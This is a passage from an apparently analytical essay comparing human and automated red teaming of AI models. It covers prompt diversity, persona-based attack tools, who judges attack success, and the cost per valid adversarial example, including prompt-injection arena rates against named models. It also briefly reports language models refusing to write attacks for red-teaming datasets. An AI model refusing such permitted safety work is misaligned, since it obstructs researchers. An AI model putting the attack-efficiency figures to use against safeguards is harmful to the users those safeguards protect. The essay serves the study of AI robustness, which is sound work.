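Two of the full method's three success rates were lower than those of the human prompts, one by a quarter and the other by more than a third, while the remaining rate was more than twice as high. Quaye and colleagues nevertheless call the results comparable. The nudity detector and the Stable Diffusion filter both look mainly for sexual content, so it is odd that one rate rose and the other fell. The nudity detector also flagged 31% of the pictures from expanded bias prompts, compared with 36% of those from sexual ones. Some of those flags may be false alarms.

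The classifiers are also poorly suited to detecting the failures that make the study interesting. A single picture of Muslims at prayer is harmless, and the problem is visible only to someone who looks at several and knows who is missing, but here each generator produced only one picture per prompt. The comparison probably also favours people, because the human row uses pictures that contest participants chose to submit, while the machine rows include every picture.

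Variety is easier to compare. The expanded set names nine times as many places as the human one, but it has almost 28 times as many prompts, and one of the strategies told the models to change the place. Quaye and colleagues also report Shannon entropy, which takes into account how evenly the mentions are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each place's share of all mentions. If every place came up equally often, 2^H would equal the number of places. The entropy H rose from 5.28 to 7.48, which is like going from 39 equally common places to 179, so by this measure the variety grew less than fivefold.

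The 1,050 prompts that the language model wrote from strategies alone allow a fairer comparison, because they are close in number to the 1,000 prompts from contest participants. The model's prompts named 130 places, more than twice as many as the human prompts.

A language model can name a place in a prompt without knowing much about it. Quaye and colleagues warn that some of the expanded prompts may rely on stereotypes, and that language models trained mainly on English text can miss cultural details. If the human seeds are narrow, the expansion may also repeat their omissions thousands of times. Someone who lives in a country might notice an insult in a picture that the language model and the classifiers would miss. The study didn't test this, since no local raters judged the new pictures.

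*Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same method, reports similar results for three collections of seed prompts, with coverage of places and groups growing about twentyfold on average. The paper presents human insight as irreplaceable, but other researchers are trying to automate the whole search. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a system that needs no training, in which one model revises the prompts and another judges them together with the pictures. Human seeds may turn out to be a useful starting point for finding this kind of failure, but not a requirement.

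### What people take from machine suggestions

People can also use a machine's ideas without letting it run the whole search. *PersonaTeaming* observed 11 industry practitioners using an interactive version of its persona-based attacker. Each practitioner spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 minutes with a tool that offered fixed types of risk and styles of attack, and 30 minutes with the persona tool. In the last session, they described a person and then edited the prompts that the tool wrote from that person's viewpoint.

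Prompts based on their own descriptions surprised all the participants, who said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. They rarely followed the tool's further suggestions exactly. For example, a suggestion about a character's technical skills led one participant to an approach the tool hadn't mentioned. Some suggestions were useful because they were a little unrealistic and interrupted a run of similar attempts.

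The tool also affected what people were willing to write. Ten of the 11 participants described themselves at least once, but they were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as "I" than when using an invented character. Human attackers may therefore leave some failures unexplored because the search is unpleasant, and a program can take over part of that work. Language models also sometimes refuse to write attacks, as they did for some of the Seed2Harvest prompts.

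One participant thought most of the machine's prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it. This criticism is more specific than a low variety score, and it suggests that human editors could help correct the problem. Participants broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human red-teamers.

Participants who made more edits to the machine's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the one who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. *PersonaTeaming* takes this as a reason to spend time on editing. But an edited prompt is usually another attempt, so more edits would bring more successes even if the edits were no better than random changes. Writing personas also left less time for attacks.

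The study had 11 participants, most of them from the researchers' own network or its contacts, so even a strong correlation is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first correlation runs from 0.35 to 0.94. Everyone used the persona tool last and for longest, so practice and extra time could explain much of its apparent benefit. Participants' reports about getting ideas are better evidence than the count of successes, though they show only that participants found the ideas helpful.

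The study also can't show whether people and machines together find new kinds of harm, because participants began with prompts that already had a harmful purpose. The automated experiments have the same limit, because their harms came from an existing list. Personas did change the approach used in those experiments. Successful prompts written with personas of ordinary users contained more words about stories and persuasion, while those written without personas often had a historical setting.

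### Who judges the results

The argument that people judge better combines two tasks: deciding what should count as harm and applying that decision to thousands of replies.

Ahmad and colleagues describe a major difficulty that follows a round of human red teaming, which is working out whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, staff must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Quaye and colleagues argue that there can't be one definition of safety for everyone, because people's views depend on their values and experience. No test of accuracy can settle such decisions, so the case for having people make them is mainly about who should have a say, though a company could ask a model for advice.

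On the second task, the practitioners again draw on experience. At DEF CON in 2024, contestants had to show that a model departed from its published description too often for chance to explain. According to CSET, a team of judges worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand. That shows how much work human judgement can take, but nobody compared the judges' decisions with a program's.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o's verdicts on attacks checked by people, who found errors in both directions. This supports human review of GPT-4o's verdicts, but that model is now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The choice of judge can still affect the results. Feffer and colleagues concede that a different classifier could have changed their success rates completely.

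People aren't perfect judges either. Anthropic's attackers and reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging to get harder as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to assess advanced answers.

These limits suggest using human judgement sparingly, where it matters most. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) proposed a workshop on this problem, including how to calibrate automated methods against human experts. OpenAI had already combined human and automated testing for its image generator DALL-E 3. People found gaps in the system, GPT-4 wrote more prompts based on theirs, and a GPT-4 classifier checked how the system handled the larger set.

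### What OpenAI still leaves to people

OpenAI still needs human testers for attacks that unfold over several messages or use images, according to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*. This isn't evidence that people are generally more creative or better judges than machines.

The gaps may also be specific to GPT-Red. Feffer and colleagues review several automated methods designed for long conversations, such as Crescendo and X-Teaming. These methods may not match skilled people, but their existence makes a permanent human advantage in long conversations less likely.

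OpenAI's 2024 paper also gives independence as a reason for using outside testers. An outside expert has less reason than the developer to overlook an embarrassing failure, and the public may trust the results more. GPT-Red would lack this independence even if it became better than people at every kind of attack, because it is OpenAI's own model testing OpenAI's products.

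## The cost of a valid and useful example

A developer who collects adversarial examples also pays for attempts that fail to fool the model and for successes that turn out to be invalid. The price of one usable example is

price per valid break = cost per attempt / (success rate × validity rate) + checking

The success rate is the share of attempts that fool the model, and the validity rate is the share of those successes that are valid. If an attempt costs $1, half of the attempts succeed and half of the successes are valid, the developer spends $4 on attempts for each valid success. The developer must also check the successes that turn out to be invalid, so at 50 cents per check, checking adds $1. As Nasr and colleagues warn, the cost of an attempt differs greatly between people and programs, so success rates alone can't show which source is cheaper.

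### Two prices for human-written breaks

In the film-review study, Mozes and colleagues paid each crowdworker $12.40 to work on 16 texts, twelve in the practice tasks and four in the final one. In the final task, 48.8% of the altered reviews fooled the classifier, and 58% of those kept their sentiment. Spreading the pay over all 16 texts gives a cost of 78 cents per text and about $2.70 per valid example, meaning one that fooled the classifier and kept its sentiment. But only the final task supplied examples for the comparison, and dividing the pay among its four reviews alone raises the cost to about $11 per valid example. A developer who gave the same workers many batches would pay for the practice only once, so this cost would fall over time.

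Even $11 may be too low. Mozes and colleagues expected the whole job to take less than an hour, but the final task alone took 111 minutes on average. At $12.40 an hour, that time would have cost $23 per worker, or about $20 per valid break. (Some of the 111 minutes may have been breaks from work.)

Checking was cheap by comparison. Raters earned £1.50 for 30 ratings, and each text received 3.55 ratings on average, so checking sentiment texts cost roughly 25 cents each. Because 42% of the texts that fooled the model failed this check, checking added about 40 cents to the cost of each valid one.

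TextFooler involved no wages, but it made 515 queries per valid break. At about 2 cents per query, it would cost as much as the $11 for people. SememePSO made almost 141,000 queries per valid break, so it would reach $11 at less than a hundredth of a cent per query. A small classifier on the developer's own computer is very cheap to query, but a large commercial model may not be.

The prompt injection arena awarded $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.60 per success. This leaves out the cost of running the models and the platform, and all the unpaid work. Participants made about 31 attempts per success. If each attempt took two minutes and their time was worth $15 an hour, that time would be worth almost $16 per success. A company that hired people to do the same work would have to pay for this time, though the organisers did not.

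The $4.60 is also an average across easy and hard targets. Prize money came to about 15 cents per attempt. At the success rates Dziemian and colleagues report, a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 12 attempts, or $1.70 in prizes, while one on Claude Opus 4.5 took about 200, or $29.

### Human prices rise as models improve

In the 2021 live test of question-answering models, synthetic training data lowered the rate at which workers fooled the model from 17.6% to 8.8%. Workers therefore needed an average of 11.4 attempts, up from 5.7, to produce a break, meaning a valid question that fooled the model. They earned 20 cents per question plus a fixed 50-cent bonus per break, so the pay per break less than doubled. It works out to $1.64 before and $2.77 after. The pooled fooling rates, which determine a project's actual bill, were 15.5% and 6.7%, or $1.79 and $3.49 per break. These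 amounts exclude the cost of the expert checks in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*.

The cost rose again with the next model. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), workers wrote questions to fool a version of ELECTRA that had also been trained on synthetic questions. Only 1.86% of their questions were valid and fooled the model, partly because the checks were stricter. Each of these took 81 minutes of writing, or about $20 at $15 an hour.

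Other tasks show the same trend. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 in the first round of Adversarial NLI to 6.4 in the second, and Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds got harder. The contractors in the injury-filter project took about twice as long to find a failure after Ziegler and colleagues had trained the classifier on earlier failures.

The rarer breaks may be worth more, though, as the arena attacks that also worked on other models suggest.

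### When a machine attacker pays for itself

A machine attacker has a fixed cost, F, for building it, and a price, m, for each further valid break. If people charge h per valid break, then n breaks cost h × n from people and F + m × n from the machine. The two are equal when

n = F / (h − m)

Suppose, with invented figures, that building the attacker costs $99,000, each human-written break costs $10, and each machine-written break costs an additional 10 cents. Each machine-written break then saves $9.90, so the two methods cost the same at 99,000 / 9.90, or 10,000 breaks.

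| Valid breaks | Cost from people | Cost from the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $99,100 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $109,000 |

If the target model becomes more robust and both humans and the machine succeed half as often, h and m double and the break-even point falls to 5,000. Machine generation is therefore a better choice against more robust models, provided it still works on them. A developer who has to build a new attacker for every new model pays F each time.

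Human checking can favour human writers over machine generation. Suppose each check costs $2, and 80% of the human writers' successes are valid but only 25% of the machine's. Checking then adds $2.50 to h and $8 to m, which raises the break-even point from 10,000 examples to 22,500. If m is higher than h, the machine never breaks even.

F varies greatly. GPT-Red's training needed so much computing that only a developer with many products and model versions could easily spread the cost. For the 2021 question generator, F depends on whether the developer already has AdversarialQA, a dataset that cost about $27,000. The paper on the generator describes its gains as coming at no additional annotation cost, which is true for a team that already has the dataset. For a team starting from nothing, the dataset adds about 9 cents to the cost of each of the 314,811 synthetic questions in the best training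 set, before any computing costs.

### What machine attacks cost in 2025 and 2026

Attackers built from existing language models can have a much smaller fixed cost. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent developed an attack program and produced two sets of 200 prompts. The whole run took about 15 hours and cost $116, or 29 cents per prompt. Testing each additional target cost $1 to $3. Judge models accounted for more than half of the spending.

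Each prompt costs 29 cents, whether or not it works. This figure also depends on judges whose errors affect the validity rate. When Gautam and colleagues compared their judges with human labels on 1,100 responses from existing datasets, a third of the responses the judges called harmful were harmless. New scoring instructions cut this to 9%. A developer who trusted the judges before this change would have underestimated the price of a valid break by about a third.

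*AMT-X* (2026) reports a lower price of 6.7 cents per attack, where each attack is a conversation of several messages. The attacker model accounted for 2.0 cents and the target's replies for 4.6. The estimate has no separate entry for judging.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) puts the cost of developing its attacker at about $20, not counting a subscription to the coding tool that did much of the work. After that, the main expense is querying the target, up to ten times per attack. The paper estimates that training an attacker by reinforcement learning might take 10,000 queries, which would cost more than $100 for a target like GPT-5. At that rate, about a cent per query, SememePSO's search would cost some $1,400 per valid break. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning also tend to work poorly on other targets, so a developer may have to spend the $100 again for each new target.

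Failed attempts can be the largest part of the cost of a valid example. *AIRTBench* (2025) had language models work on security challenges by themselves. Successful runs typically cost between a fifth of a cent and $6.06, while failed runs cost between 10 cents and $133.35, so the average cost of a successful run would greatly understate the cost of getting one success, which includes the failed runs. The most successful model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cost $6.70 per run, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 13 cents. On challenges that Gemini could solve at all, it would be better value unless Claude succeeded more than 50 times as often.

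### Checking as the main expense

Judging can cost far more than writing, even when a model does both. Banerjee and colleagues spent $15.56 on generating conversations for their helpfulness data and $1,052.67 on having a model choose the better of two replies in each. The model judged every pair 32 times, which accounts for much of that cost. Each pair still cost only about a cent, compared with the $1.30 they assumed for a human pair, based on what Anthropic had paid its crowdworkers for attacks.

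*When Scanners Lie* (2026) gives $14.86 as the price of a scan with automated attacks. This covers the target's replies but not the cost of using a language model to judge them.

Having a person check an example costs much more than having a model check it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid 8.3 cents for each human label on German TikTok comments and 0.1 cents for each label from GPT-5.2. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 machine labels ($28) did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels ($316). But the comments weren't adversarial, and the result depended on asking GPT-5.2 the same two simple questions that the human labellers had answered. People also labelled the 1,200 comments used to develop and test the classifiers.

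Many developers compromise by having people check a sample. *When Scanners Lie* tested its automatic verifier on 200 human-checked responses and found it was right 93% of the time. For *CHASE* (2026), three of the paper's authors rated 100 pairs of prompts and replies without pay, so their work would not appear in a budget. Checking a fixed sample adds to F but not to m, so further examples stay cheap, but the judge's remaining mistakes go into the training data.

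If people have to check every success, checking can cost far more than generation. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of attempts succeed and half of the successes are valid. Generating a valid break then costs 40 cents. If an expert who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes on each success, checking adds $10 per valid break, and a cheaper generator would hardly reduce the total. These figures are invented, but labelling WANLI cost about 40 times as much as generating its text. Most of the practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) consider human judgement necessary for assessing adversarial datasets, though they report no agreed standard for choosing the people who do it.

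### Robustness per dollar

A developer who chooses the source with the lowest cost per valid break can choose the wrong one. If each attempt cost the same, TextFooler's valid breaks in the inference experiments would be about a third cheaper than those from direct imitation of human attackers, but they were much worse training data.

*Models in the Loop* found a similar problem when it gave workers machine-written questions to edit. In one version, the software first showed workers questions that a model had answered badly, but didn't ask them to fool a model. They produced a valid break every 29 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for workers who tried to fool the model without suggestions. Yet a model trained on 2,000 of the assisted questions scored 26.1 F1 on the BERT-fooling test, compared with 34.2 for one trained on 2,000 of the unassisted questions. Fewer than 5% of the questions in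 both sets were breaks, so much of their training value probably came from the other questions, which a price per break doesn't count. Other versions of the tool produced better training data than unassisted adversarial writing, by up to 6.1 F1.

Duplicates also make breaks look cheaper than they are. At the average price, the arena's group of 63 nearly identical attacks would cost about $290 and represent roughly one idea.

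A better measure is the gain in robustness divided by the total cost, but it depends on which data gets the credit. In the 2021 live test, adding AdversarialQA lowered the average fooling rate from 20.7% to 17.6%. The dataset cost $27,000, or about $8,700 per percentage point. The synthetic questions lowered the rate by another 8.8 points for the price of some computing, but their generator had learned from the human data, so crediting that gain to the synthetic questions alone undervalues the human data. Together, the two sources lowered the rate by 11.9 points, at about $2,300 per point plus computing. The study measured the gain in robustness but not the full cost of the synthetic questions.

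Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, came closer by measuring robustness at a fixed budget, though both of their sources were human. Workers either wrote new yes-or-no questions or made small edits to existing ones, usually to reverse the answer. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, a group of one new question and c − 1 edits costs 1 + (c − 1) × r. An edit cost 20 cents, and Khashabi and colleagues assumed that a new question would cost 60 cents, so r is 1/3. A group of four then costs 2 units, and a budget of 1,500 units buys 3,000 questions, compared with 1,500 if all of them are new.

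At that price, training on the groups made RoBERTa about 10% more accurate on questions that experts had edited. Edits were still a better purchase than new questions when they cost 60% as much, and about equally good when they cost the same. Khashabi and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink if workers make too many similar versions of one question.

Other studies compared human and machine data at equal cost but didn't measure resistance to attack. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) assumed that a human-written training example cost 50 cents and calculated that a machine-written one cost 1 or 2 cents. On one test, human examples gave better results than the same number of machine examples, but worse results than machine examples bought with the same money. Banerjee and colleagues found that most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. For one model,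 raising the budget from $400 to $1,000 lowered the share of its replies that a judge preferred, from 88% to 79%. On the helpfulness task, human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only at a budget of $13,000.

Ashok and May estimated how much more a human example can cost than a synthetic one and still be worth buying. They measured how accuracy grew with the amount of synthetic data, then added 200 human examples and calculated how many more synthetic ones would have given the same gain. For WANLI, the median estimate was about 16,900 synthetic examples, or 85 for each human one. (The paper gives a ratio of 73 but swaps the human and synthetic prices when explaining it.) If a synthetic example costs 1 cent, a human one is worth up to about 85 cents. The same calculation gives about $1.85 for a question-answering dataset based on fairy tales, and only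 a little over 1 cent for the fact-checking dataset FEVER.
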